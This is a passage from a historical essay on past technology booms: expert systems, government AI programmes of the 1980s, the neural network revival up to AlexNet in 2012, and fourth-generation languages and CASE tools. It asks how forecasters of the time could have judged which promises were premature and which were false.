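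### Selling expert systems to everyone else

Almost every magazine article and textbook chapter on expert systems told the story of XCON, and other companies wanted the same result. By 1988, according to the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, DEC had 40 expert systems in use. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year. DuPont's savings averaged $100,000 a year for each system in use. XCON's were a few hundred times larger, so a manager who used XCON to estimate the value of an ordinary expert system would have guessed far too high.

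Investors were making similar guesses. Estimates for 1985 put commercial investment at about $1 billion. Peter Hart, who left a corporate AI laboratory to co-found one of the new companies, recalled that another seemed to appear every week. Feigenbaum co-founded three of them. Four firms led the market for tools: Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group, which John McDermott founded. They sold consulting and shells much like Emycin.

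The shells were a poor business. The expensive part of building an expert system was turning specialists' knowledge into rules, and customers who bought an empty shell still had to do that themselves. Senator writes that customers wanted finished products for their own line of work. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, an MIT thesis based on more than twenty interviews with people from the industry, adds that the sellers made several mistakes. The founders were academics with little management experience, the firms never settled whether they were selling products or consulting, and their software often did not work with customers' existing computers. The four firms disappeared slowly. The British company Logica bought Carnegie Group in 1998, Inference was sold in 1999, Teknowledge closed some time between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp lasted until 2019.

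Most AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary computers, so two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., built expensive workstations with processors designed to run it. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, describe how programmers used the large displays and flexible software of these machines to work out what a program should do while they were writing it. But Lisp machines sold in small numbers. Companies such as Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to many more customers, which gave them more money to improve their products, and their machines soon did the same work for far less. The Lisp machine makers would have been in trouble even if expert systems had fulfilled every promise, because customers could run them on cheaper computers. Their collapse is therefore poor evidence about the capability of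 AI, though it is good evidence about the economics of specialised hardware.

Whether the systems stayed in use is a better measure of the software than the fate of the companies that sold it. Gill (1995, *MIS Quarterly*) telephoned companies to ask what had become of commercial expert systems drawn from a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse, while about a third were thriving. Gill found that the more important causes of disuse were users who never accepted the system, developers who left, trouble handing the system over to a maintenance team, and changes in the company's priorities. Failure to meet technical or economic goals did not explain the losses.

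Gill classes these causes as managerial, but two of them look like the maintenance problem that XCON had. A developer's departure ends the use of an expert system only if nobody else can maintain it, and few people could maintain several hundred interacting rules that somebody else had written. The survival rate is also hard to interpret without a comparison, since plenty of ordinary business software from 1987 must have been out of use by 1992. The survey does show that not all of the systems were fraudulent or useless.

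Wall Street's disappointment was much greater. Forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market for expert systems, but Gill reports that the actual market was roughly a tenth of that size. Meanwhile, people kept building and using them. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* counted 440 in published accounts, 97% of which had appeared since 1986. Companies tend to publish their successes, so the survey can't be used to estimate the failure rate, but it shows that useful systems existed in many areas of business. The trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies also noted that companies using the technology had grown steadily more confident over three years, although most of their data-processing staff remained sceptical. Rule-based processing eventually became an ordinary feature of other software, including Oracle's databases. A forecaster in 1989 would have considered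 expert systems a complete failure based on share prices, but a modest success based on use.

### Why databases lasted

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and went on sale at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Researchers in universities and company laboratories built impressive prototypes of each, and start-ups with close ties to those universities sold them as general tools. Pioneers of both won the Turing Award. Almost every large organisation came to use relational databases, and Oracle became one of the most successful companies in the world, but most of the expert systems industry was gone within a decade.

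Academic founders, ambitious claims and doubts about practicality cannot by themselves explain why expert systems failed, however plausible they sound in hindsight, because databases had them too. These features had a likelihood ratio close to one, so an investor in 1980 could not have used them to choose between the two technologies.

Haigh's explanation is that companies bought software to automate expertise but then had to hire new experts to maintain it, at a time when a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages. Another reason was probably that expert systems were harder to fill with information than databases. A company already had customer records and invoices that clerks could type into a database. The knowledge for an expert system was in people's heads, and those people often could not explain it without months of questioning. An investor could have learned this in 1980 by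 asking what a customer would have to do after buying the product.

### Japan's challenge and the American reply

Governments joined the boom soon after businesses did. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to develop new computers and AI software, including programs that people could address in ordinary language. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, puts its budget at $500 million.

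Feigenbaum had advised the Japanese planners and praised the project in a speech at its launch. He then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan was trying to become the world's dominant industrial power by taking over the "knowledge industry", and that the United States needed a large national project in response. Feigenbaum had also co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two companies that stood to gain from such a project. Garvey points out that the Japanese project was basic research and included no plans for commercial products.

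The campaign led to new research efforts in the United States and Europe. Thirteen American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, a plan to spend about $1 billion over ten years. Britain committed $500 million to its Alvey programme, and the European Community put $1.5 billion over five years into its ESPRIT programme.

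Each of these programmes was partly a response to another. Feigenbaum's warnings about Japan helped persuade Congress to fund Strategic Computing, and according to Garvey, the size of Strategic Computing's budget inspired ESPRIT. An observer in 1984 who treated the budgets as independent judgements that AI was about to succeed would have counted much of the same evidence several times. Reviewing Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book in 1983, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum remarked that 25 years earlier Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had described nearly the same ambitions as close to fulfilment.

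The Japanese project aimed to make AI a reality by 1992, as Phillips puts it, and it did not achieve all its goals. According to the books she reviews, the causes were excessive expectations, the difficulty of creating a new kind of laboratory in Japan, and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers. Phillips herself concludes that the American fears were unfounded. The project's aim was so broad that people could argue about how badly Japan had missed it, but Japan had clearly not taken over the computer industry by 1992.

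Strategic Computing had a more concrete test, a self-driving military vehicle meant to demonstrate expert systems, language and vision together. DARPA had told Congress that existing methods in these fields were ready for large-scale use once computers became fast enough. It gave up the vehicle at the end of 1987, four years into the ten-year plan. Work on speech recognition went well, and DARPA-funded research on Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicle was an important foundation for later self-driving cars. DARPA's leaders still let the programme fade and moved the emphasis to high-performance numerical computing, though the agency also commissioned a study of neural networks around that time. Federal budget cuts also contributed to the programme's end. So the end of Strategic Computing, like the cuts of the 1970s, makes the research look less successful than it was. The vehicle's failure is firmer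 evidence, because it contradicts DARPA's specific claim that the methods were ready and only the hardware was lacking.

The most ambitious project of the period was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat led at MCC. Lenat wanted to overcome the brittleness of expert systems by giving a program the everyday knowledge that experts don't think to mention because every adult has it. He estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of this knowledge by hand would take about 2,000 person-years, after which he expected the program to know enough to learn the rest by reading. It did not reach that point, partly because Lenat's team found it impossible to keep so much knowledge consistent. A private company took over Cyc in 1994 and has since expanded it to 30 million rules. Outsiders could not easily judge the plan because its main benefit was expected only after decades of manual entry, and slow progress before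 then could always be explained by the work still to be done.

### The 1984 panel

Some AI researchers were worried well before the money ran out. In the summer of 1984, at the field's main American conference, the Yale professor Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote XCON) chaired a discussion later published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He asked the audience to imagine that, five years later, Strategic Computing had collapsed because its vehicles did not drive, the Fifth Generation had gone nowhere, every start-up had failed, large companies had lost interest, and researchers were renaming their projects because nobody would fund anything called AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

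Haigh writes that by the end of the 1980s the disaster was taking place just as McDermott had described it, which is mostly right. DARPA had given up its vehicle, most of the hardware makers were in trouble, and researchers who worked on learning from data called their subject machine learning or pattern recognition. But some start-ups survived into the 1990s and beyond, and in South Korea funding and publications rose steadily during the supposed winter.

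McDermott went on to say that he did not think the scenario was very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". He described it so that his colleagues would take steps to prevent it. People who cite the panel as a successful prediction leave this out. The panel is evidence that an informed person could imagine the bust in detail five years ahead, which is easier than judging it likely.

The other speakers made arguments we can check against what happened. Roger Schank, also of Yale, had the best account of how the bust would happen. He said large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, so they were staffing the groups with programmers who had read a book or two. He predicted that when those groups produced less than expected, the companies' presidents would complain to senior Pentagon officials and research funding would suffer. The first half of his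 account closely fits Haigh's and Gill's later findings. The link from disappointed executives to Pentagon funding is less certain, because DARPA had its own disappointments.

Ronald Ohlander of DARPA correctly expected a shakeout among the hardware makers and expert system companies "in the not too distant future". He also expected enough successes to hold people's interest, and thought that government funding would last and probably grow. Asked whether DARPA might drop speech research again, as it had in the 1970s, he said there was no chance. DARPA did keep funding speech research, but he was wrong about the programme as a whole. He may have forecast the companies' future better because he was watching them from outside, whereas he worked for the agency whose funding he was predicting.

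John McDermott was the most optimistic. He argued that customers who got something useful would be content even if they had hoped for more, and that in a few years there would be a long list of working expert systems. Later surveys show that the list did grow long, but the investors left anyway. McDermott wrongly assumed that people would compare the technology with what they had before, when many had paid for staff, machines and shares based on what they expected to get.

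An audience member asked the panel to name operationally successful expert systems besides XCON, which was fast becoming "ancient history". McDermott named several, including ACE and the Drilling Advisor, but said he did not know how much the companies used them or what they saved. He was more confident about a few smaller systems at DEC, which meant that after four years of heavy publicity, a leading expert in the field could vouch for working systems at only one company.

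A forecaster in that room had other warnings. Within months, Polit would explain in his article that maintenance was probably the largest cost and that DEC had needed a year to learn how to do it. In a September 1984 draft, *Basic research in AI committee*, John McCarthy noted that almost all the new commercial effort went into applying existing technology and that few if any companies were doing basic research. That made it less likely that someone would fix brittleness before customers lost patience. These warnings made the $4 billion market forecast look very doubtful, though they didn't prove that a bust was coming.

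### What kind of precedent this is

The published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined support his view that the excitement of the early 1980s was about narrow, useful programs. They include only three individual predictions of human-level AI from between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The press was also more careful than its reputation suggests. Fortune magazine opened a 1982 article by asking whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, then spent most of it on how hard it was to make even simple programs work. In 1984 the magazine warned that expert systems would rarely outperform human experts.

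The main promise to customers was that a program could take over one narrow, expensive task, and XCON shows that this was sometimes true. Some expectations went further. Weizenbaum fairly criticised the language surrounding the Fifth Generation, and Schank told the 1984 panel about a property developer who believed that expert systems already contained everything a person knew.

This makes the episode a weak precedent for forecasts of human-level AI. It is a much closer precedent for predictions that a tool that works well at one company will soon be profitable for thousands of others. The reports of what XCON could do were roughly right, but the forecast for the industry was about ten times too high, which suggests discounting such market forecasts much more heavily than reports of what the tool can do.

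If AI failed to deliver even these modest promises, that is still some reason to trust larger ones less, but the inference depends on the larger promises failing for similar reasons. Expert systems stalled mainly because people had to write every rule by hand and keep rewriting the rules as the world changed, so the precedent is strongest for technologies that require the same manual work.

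## The second neural network boom and its delayed success, 1986–2012

Neural networks learn from examples, so nobody has to write or maintain their rules. They therefore seemed to solve the problem that was causing expert systems to fail, and interest in them revived in the late 1980s as investors gave up on the rule-based companies. Researchers also had a practical way to train a network with several layers, which the perceptron groups of the 1960s had looked for and never found.

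### Backpropagation

A hidden unit lies between the inputs and the output. The perceptron's rule can't train one because the trainer knows the correct output but not the correct value for the hidden unit. For each weight, backpropagation calculates how steeply the final error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

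Backpropagation needs smooth units, and a common one uses the sigmoid function,

output = 1 / (1 + e^−s),

where s is the weighted total minus the threshold. The output climbs gradually from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and is 0.5 when s is 0.

No single unit can compute exclusive-or, but a network with two layers of weights can. It needs two hidden units, A and B, and an output unit:

- A gives each input a weight of 20 and has a threshold of 10, so it comes on if at least one input is on.
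- B gives each input a weight of 20 and has a threshold of 30, so it comes on only if both are on.
- The output unit gives A a weight of 20 and B a weight of −20, with a threshold of 10, so it comes on if A is on and B is off.

With one input on, s at the output unit is about 20 − 10 = 10, and the output is above 0.999. With both on, s is about 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, and the output is below 0.001.

A person can pick those weights by hand for a problem this small. To see how training finds them, take a half-trained network with both inputs on, so that the right answer is 0. Suppose A currently gives 0.8 and B gives 0.5, the output unit weights them at 2 and −1, and the network's answer is 0.5. One round of backpropagation goes like this:

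1. The answer is too high by 0.5. The slope of a sigmoid unit is its output times one minus its output, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying the two gives the output unit an error signal of 0.125.
2. Each weight into the output unit changes by the error signal times whatever came along that connection. With a step size of 1, A's weight falls by 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1, to 1.9, and B's falls by 0.125 × 0.5, to about −1.06.
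3. The error signal then travels back along the old weights. A receives 0.125 × 2, times its own slope of 0.16, which is 0.04. B receives 0.125 × −1, times its slope of 0.25, which is about −0.03.
4. Both inputs are 1, so each of A's input weights falls by 0.04 and each of B's rises by about 0.03.

B now responds more strongly when both inputs are on, and its response lowers the output more. It has started to become the finished network's "both on" detector, although nobody programmed it to. One backward pass computes the change for every weight in the network. Unlike the perceptron's rule, backpropagation is not guaranteed to find a solution when one exists.

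Several people invented backpropagation independently. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a 2012 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton credits the control theorists Bryson and Ho with a linear version in the late 1960s and Paul Werbos with probably the first full version, in a 1974 thesis. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams rediscovered it in 1981, tried it on one problem, got poor results and dropped it. Hinton returned to the same problem in 1985 and the method worked pretty well. The three published their famous paper in *Nature* the next year. It is understandable that outsiders misjudged the method, since its own inventors did so for four years after one bad trial.

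Peter Norvig, later Google's director of research, was one of those outsiders. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) reprints an interview in which Norvig remembers hearing Hinton talk about neural networks at Berkeley in about 1981. The graduate students built a network that learned exclusive-or. They then ran it on a real problem for two days, and when it still hadn't converged, they went back to knowledge-based systems. Norvig thinks a modern computer would probably have finished in five seconds.

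### The boom in figures

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers held its first conference on neural networks in San Diego in June 1987. About 2,000 people came, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), though Olazaran gives 1,500. The new International Neural Network Society had 1,200 members by the end of that year and 3,500 by 1989. Most of the researchers who answered a 1990 survey had entered the field in the late 1980s, and the people who ran the survey called these newcomers "bandwagoners".

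The number of neural network companies also grew. Twenty-five vendors showed products in San Diego, and by December 1990 one estimate put the worldwide total at about 300. Johnson's *Neural Network Startups Proliferate Across The U.S* reported on dozens of small start-ups and noted that customers could already buy programs to predict stock market movements.

Government money arrived more slowly. In October 1987, DARPA commissioned a study of the field, directed by Bernard Widrow. The study led to a proposal for a programme of $390 million over eight years, though Widrow had wanted to ask for five times as much. DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, or about $14 million a year instead of the proposed $49 million. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who sponsored the study, told a conference in 1988 that the technology was more important than the atom bomb. But Fields, the agency's deputy director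 of research, called the programme a gamble. It rested on a belief that large networks would do well on large problems, even though small networks had shown only limited performance on small ones. Fields admitted that "the theory of neural nets is not good enough to support that statement."

Fields had identified the central question. The belief was right, but in 1988 nobody had a network large enough to test it. Decades later, researchers measured the effect and called it a scaling law.

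### What DARPA's panels found

The study's panels heard about 250 presentations in five months. The physicist Richard Feynman, who spoke to them shortly before he died, asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques did the same job. The panels kept returning to these questions.

Researchers described 77 applications, of which four had reached the field. Nestor sold a program that judged loan applications and was as good as the best human loan officer at spotting bad risks. Intel had a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words. GTE was installing a single-layer monitor on a light-bulb production line. The greatest commercial success was a single-unit device that steadied voice signals on nearly all long-distance telephone lines. So at least two of the four products used neither hidden layers nor backpropagation, and the telephone device was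 an adaptive filter of the kind Widrow had turned to in the 1960s.

The demonstrations that did use backpropagation mostly did about as well as older methods. A network trained on 104 sonar echoes to tell undersea mines from rocks classified 90% of another 104 correctly, about as well as human operators and conventional programs. A vowel recogniser had the same error rate as the best conventional classifier. Applying Feynman's last question to these results would have shown a promising method with no clear advantage yet.

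The study's weak point was its forecast of computing power. It measured speed in connections per second, where each connection takes one multiplication and one addition. It put the simulators of 1988 at roughly 10 million a second and a fly at a billion. It forecast that within five or six years new hardware would process a trillion (10^12) connections a second and store 10 billion. It concluded that research would meet no major hardware bottleneck if a balanced development programme went ahead.

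Bell Laboratories' timings show how far off this was. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 comparison of ways to read handwritten digits, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues ran LeNet 5, a network with 340,000 connections, on a Sparc 10 workstation. It took 0.04 seconds per digit, or about 8.5 million connections a second. The laboratory also had a purpose-built circuit board that read 1,000 digits a second.

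| Year | Hardware | Connections per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Sun 3 workstation | 250,000 |
| 1988 | Better simulators in use | about 10 million |
| 1993–94 | DARPA study's forecast | 1 trillion |
| 1995 | Sparc 10 workstation | about 8.5 million |
| 1995 | Bell Laboratories' special board | roughly 100–340 million |
| 2012 | Two graphics cards (peak) | a little over 1 trillion |

These comparisons are rough, because the programs differ and one laboratory's equipment isn't the fastest in the world, but the gap is a factor of thousands. The forecast required a 100,000-fold gain in at most six years, or a doubling about every four months, while ordinary computers were doubling in speed about every year and a half. The panels were counting on new technologies such as gallium arsenide, charge-coupled devices, analogue chips and optics to make up the difference. They also assumed steady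 funding, and DARPA approved only a fraction of it. But it was graphics cards, developed for video games, that finally delivered a trillion connections a second at a price a university group could afford, and these mass-market products beat specialised machines much as others had beaten Lisp machines.

The panels were right about what would hold the field back. They wrote that too little was known about how training time would grow on large real-world problems, and warned that without better hardware the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness".

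### What worked

The most famous demonstration of the boom was NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to read English aloud. The network took seven letters at a time as input and gave the sound of the middle one. It had 80 hidden units and about 18,000 weights. After training on about a thousand words of a child's speech, it got 95% of those sounds right, and 78% in a new passage from the same child. Listeners could hear it progress from babble to intelligible speech, which helps explain its fame. DECtalk, a commercial speech synthesiser, already did the same job with hand-written rules, and NETtalk was not among the four applications listed as in use in the DARPA study.

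The neural network ALVINN came closer to doing something new. Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon trained it to steer the university's Navlab van using camera images of only 30 by 32 pixels. Later versions learned by watching a person drive for a few minutes and could then hold a lane at motorway speeds. ALVINN controlled only the steering, and a network trained on one type of road did badly on another.

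The lasting commercial success was in reading digits. Yann LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto before joining Bell Laboratories in 1988, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. At Bell Laboratories he developed convolutional networks, which suit images. Each hidden unit in the early layers receives input from one small patch of the picture, and all the units in a group share the same weights. A detector that learns to find a stroke in one place can therefore find it anywhere in the picture, which the Mark I perceptron could not do. Sharing also keeps the number of weights down. LeNet 1, an early version, did about 100,000 multiplications per digit with only about 3,000 adjustable weights.

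After successful field trials, NCR built the technology into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, according to *Between the Booms*, Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM. Cheques suited the method because there are only ten digits, the Postal Service had been willing to supply handwriting for training, and saving clerks' time had obvious value.

### Why the field stalled

Few other problems came with that much data, and even Bell Laboratories had to build up its supply slowly. Its first database held 1,200 digits written by twelve friends of the researchers, and soon proved too easy. The next had 7,064 training digits from real envelopes, and the group soon realised it was "starved for training data". By 1995 the group had 60,000. The source of the data mattered as well as the amount. In a government competition, entrants who had error rates below 1% on digits written by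 census workers did much worse on the test digits, which were written by uncooperative high-school students.

Slow computers made every experiment time-consuming. LeNet 5 took 20 days to train on a workstation. LeCun and colleagues estimated that five years earlier, training such a complex network would have taken several months, which is why nobody had considered one.

Adding more layers usually made results worse, even though deeper networks should have given the most impressive results. Step 3 of the example above shows why. Each time the error signal goes back a layer, it is multiplied by a weight and by the slope of a sigmoid, which is never more than 0.25. If the weights are around 1, the signal shrinks to a quarter or less at each layer, and after ten layers less than a millionth of it remains. The early layers then hardly learn. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem.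 Hinton says researchers made it worse by starting training with weights that were too small.

A rival method, the support vector machine, came from the same laboratory. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, dates its invention to 1991, when she was working at Bell Laboratories alongside LeCun and the mathematician Vladimir Vapnik. A support vector machine adds fixed combinations of the inputs, such as their products, and then separates the two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. One layer of weights can compute exclusive-or once the product of the two inputs is added, because x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Hinton regards these machines as perceptrons with a clever trick, since they learn only one layer, but he concedes that they needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a much better theory.

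Hinton says that by the end of the 1990s most serious researchers in machine learning had given up on backpropagation, though psychologists still used it for modelling and banks for detecting card fraud. Neural network researchers had founded and named the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, but in 2000 its organisers pointed out that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was negatively correlated with acceptance, while having "support vector machine" was positively correlated.

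Good results didn't necessarily persuade researchers to pursue neural networks. Norvig's interviewer remembered Daphne Koller, a leading machine learning researcher, saying in about 2003 that the best handwriting systems were neural networks, but that they were too ad hoc to be worth focusing on. Norvig had felt much the same, because researchers working on digit recognition seemed to be tuning their networks to individual samples. He now thinks he should have concluded from the results that the approach was good.

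### The 2012 result

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its organisers ran an annual contest on a subset of about 1.2 million, in which programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right label was not among its five best guesses. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody entered a deep neural network (one with many layers) in either year.

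The 2012 ImageNet challenge had one deep network entry, from Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever at Toronto. Their network, which became known as AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points below the runner-up's. The often-quoted figure of 15.3% comes from a version that used extra training data, according to the organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks. The winning error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015, below a trained person's rate of roughly 5%, and to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

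Much of AlexNet would have been familiar to LeCun's group in 1990, since it was a convolutional network trained by backpropagation. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) had described the approach in detail while it was out of fashion. The data, the graphics cards and some changes to the training were new. Each AlexNet unit output its total input if that was positive and 0 otherwise, so an active unit had a slope of 1 and didn't shrink the error signal passing back through it. The team also used dropout, which switches off units at random during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

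Hinton attributes the long delay to computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small. Norvig also thinks computing power made the biggest difference. They are probably right about the main cause, but Hinton also blames badly chosen starting weights, which better hardware does not fix. Researchers could in principle have found a better way to choose them in 1995, but the work would have been slow because testing one guess could take three weeks.

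The biggest change in 2012 was in other researchers' opinion of neural networks. One computer vision specialist, writing in Communications of the ACM, recalls being sceptical and telling Hinton that the field would need to see results on the real-world datasets it used, which AlexNet then supplied. An attentive forecaster could have noticed a warning in 2009, when Hinton and two graduate students spent a summer applying neural networks to speech at Microsoft. Haigh cites an account that within months they matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade.

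### Premature or false

A technological promise is false if the method could never deliver it at any achievable scale, and premature if the method will deliver it once something missing, such as data or computing power, becomes available. The promise that a single-layer perceptron would recognise objects was false, as Minsky and Papert's theorems showed. The promise of the late 1980s was premature, because the boom's method later succeeded.

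Investors lose their money whether a technology succeeds too late or never succeeds. A neural network start-up founded in 1988 would have had to survive for 24 years to see AlexNet. Sceptics who said in 1990 that neural networks would not transform computer vision or speech within the decade were correct, but those who concluded that they never would were wrong. The networks' disappointing record was much better evidence that they would not succeed soon than that they never would.

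In 1995, the digit-recognition comparison was the best evidence available on whether neural networks were a dead end or were held back by size and data. As the Bell Laboratories group enlarged its networks, the error rate fell from 1.7% for LeNet 1, with 3,000 adjustable weights, to 0.9% for LeNet 5, with 60,000. Combining three networks brought it to 0.7%, against an estimated 0.2% for people. We would expect this pattern if size and data were the limits, but a dead-end method can also improve on an easy problem before it levels off. The likelihood ratio in favor of the method being limited by size and data was therefore above one, but not large.

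The support vector machine had an error rate of 1.1% after half the training time. It had no built-in knowledge of images and would have done equally well if the pixels in every image had been scrambled in the same way. It was much slower in use, but the technique was only a few years old, and a reasonable person could have favored it over neural networks. Theory gave no reason to prefer the networks, since LeCun and colleagues admitted it was "somewhat of a mystery" that networks with so many weights worked on new examples at all.

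They nevertheless predicted that the advantage of neural networks would become more striking as training databases grew, and they were right about both the outcome and its cause. Yet two of them, Vapnik and the research group's leader, Larry Jackel, made a bet the same year. Jackel bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why large networks trained with backpropagation worked so well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both were wrong. Since two experts in the same laboratory disagreed about whether the method had a future after looking at the same results, a forecaster in 1995 should have given real weight to both possibilities.

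The date was even harder to predict. Workstations had become about 34 times faster between the Sun 3 and the Sparc 10, doubling in speed every 16 or 17 months. At that pace, they would have been a thousand times faster than in 1995 by about 2009, which is close to what happened. But the figure of a thousand comes from Hinton's 2012 lecture. In 1995, nobody knew whether neural networks needed machines ten times faster, which would have arrived by 2000 at the same pace, or a million times faster, which would have taken until about 2022.

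## Fourth-generation languages and CASE tools, 1980–1995

While neural network researchers waited for faster computers, software companies were selling tools meant to save skilled labour more directly, by writing programs. A similar hope had inspired COBOL, the standard language of business computing, in 1959. Turkovic, a software developer who published a history of such promises in 2026, writes that COBOL's designers wanted managers to be able to read it and eventually write it. Companies ended up hiring programmers to write it instead.

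By the 1980s programmers could not keep up with the demand for software. The Butler Cox Foundation (1985), a British research service for computing managers, reported that many people never requested software they needed because they did not expect their computing department to supply it promptly or economically. Hundreds of tools were on sale, and every supplier claimed to have the solution. Many were fourth-generation languages (4GLs), in which the user states the desired result and the system works out the steps.

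James Martin, a consultant, promoted fourth-generation languages in his early 1980s book *Application Development Without Programmers*. In the preface, quoted in Willison's blog post *Application development without programmers*, Martin wrote that the development of business software had changed little in twenty years and that the new languages promised "to change the entire fabric of DP [data processing] development". He expected many programmers to resist. But in that passage he predicted only that jobs would change, from the manager's to the junior programmer's, which is a weaker claim than the book's title.

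The Last One was a British program generator released in 1981 by David James, who had taken a three-day programming course, and Scotty Bambury, who ran a tyre business. In *The Last One*, Tebbutt (1981) told readers of Personal Computer World that it could become the last program a human would ever write. The user described the data files, outlined the program by choosing steps from menus, and then answered questions about details such as which field to search and what arithmetic to do. Five or six minutes later, the generator produced a program in BASIC.

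The programs Tebbutt saw were usually 100 to 200 lines long, and he called them absolutely bug free. He wrote that if a program did not work properly, the fault would be in the user's design, so "bug free" meant only that the code matched the design. Two months later, after more testing, he wrote in *Development of The Last One* that he had found several things to improve but still thought the system remarkable. He did not expect mass unemployment. He thought people who only turned designs into code would have to change jobs, but that cheaper software would attract enough new customers to improve the prospects of computing staff overall.

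### One report in two languages

Suppose a sales manager wants the total sales for each region in 1985. In SQL, a database language often classed as a 4GL, the request looks like this:

```
SELECT region, SUM(amount)
FROM sales
WHERE year = 1985
GROUP BY region;
```

The database system determines how to find the records and add them up, whereas a COBOL programmer had to write out those steps. The program first describes the length and type of each field in the sales file, then the layout of a printed line. It sorts the records by region, reads them one at a time and skips those from other years. It adds each amount to a running total until the region changes, then prints the total and resets it to zero for the next region. At the end of the file it must also print the last region's total, a step that is easy to forget. With page headings and line counts, four lines of SQL can easily become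 fifty or more of COBOL.

The saving is large because the designers of SQL expected requests of this kind. Suppose the manager instead wants to apply each customer's payment to the oldest unpaid invoice, then to the next oldest, until the money runs out, skipping any invoice the customer disputes. The order of the steps now matters, and the user of a typical 4GL has to spell it out much as a COBOL programmer would.

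In *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development*, Misra and Jalics (1988) built the same application in COBOL and in two 4GLs, dBase III and PC/Focus. Both 4GL versions were shorter, but the COBOL version ran clearly faster. The application was quickest to write in dBase III and slowest in PC/Focus, with COBOL in between.

This was a single case study, and it drew objections. Sheidler (1988), writing in *Comments, with reply* for the company that sold PC/Focus, offered a 31-line solution to a problem that Misra and Jalics had said required a roundabout one. Mresse (1988), of Zurich University, questioned the experimental setup. Misra and Jalics replied that they had never suggested 4GLs were unnecessary. Sheidler's solution is good evidence that an expert could write compact programs in PC/Focus. But the product was meant to reduce the need for experts, and two academics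 in a computing department had needed more time with it than with COBOL.

### From a diagram to a program

Computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools covered more of the work of software development than fourth-generation languages did. *The Benefits of CASE* (Jones, 1991), a study for clients of the consultancy Butler Cox, distinguishes front-end tools, which help people analyse and design a system, from back-end tools, which help them build it. The most ambitious products did both. Suppliers' claims included tenfold gains in productivity and error-free software.

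For a company that wants a program to take orders, the process would go like this:

1. An analyst draws a box for customers, a box for orders, and a line between them meaning that one customer can have many orders.
2. The tool stores the diagram in a central dictionary, along with the name, type and length of each piece of data. It warns the analyst about gaps, such as a screen that uses a credit limit nobody has defined.
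3. A designer lays out the screen and adds a rule to refuse any order that would take the customer's debt over the limit.
4. A generator turns the contents of the dictionary into database tables and a COBOL program.
5. A month later the company wants to record delivery dates, so the analyst adds a field to the diagram and generates the program again.

Regenerating the program takes much less work than searching the code for every place that a new field affects. But suppose that during the month a programmer edited the generated COBOL to let one important customer exceed the limit. The edit isn't in the dictionary, so the new program lacks it and rejects the customer's next large order. The company can repeat the edit after every regeneration, or it can maintain the COBOL by hand and let the diagram go out of date. Its staff can avoid both problems only by making every change in the dictionary,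 which requires a tool that can express every change they need.

Keeping a single dictionary was hard even without such edits. At CCHA Housing, a British housing association with six developers, each modeller built a separate model, and staff later had to combine them and sort out duplicates. Two regions of British Gas reportedly had trouble with version control while rewriting their corporate systems in IEF, a CASE tool from James Martin's consultancy.

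### Brooks's arithmetic

The best-known argument that such tools would disappoint came from Frederick Brooks, a professor at the University of North Carolina who had managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

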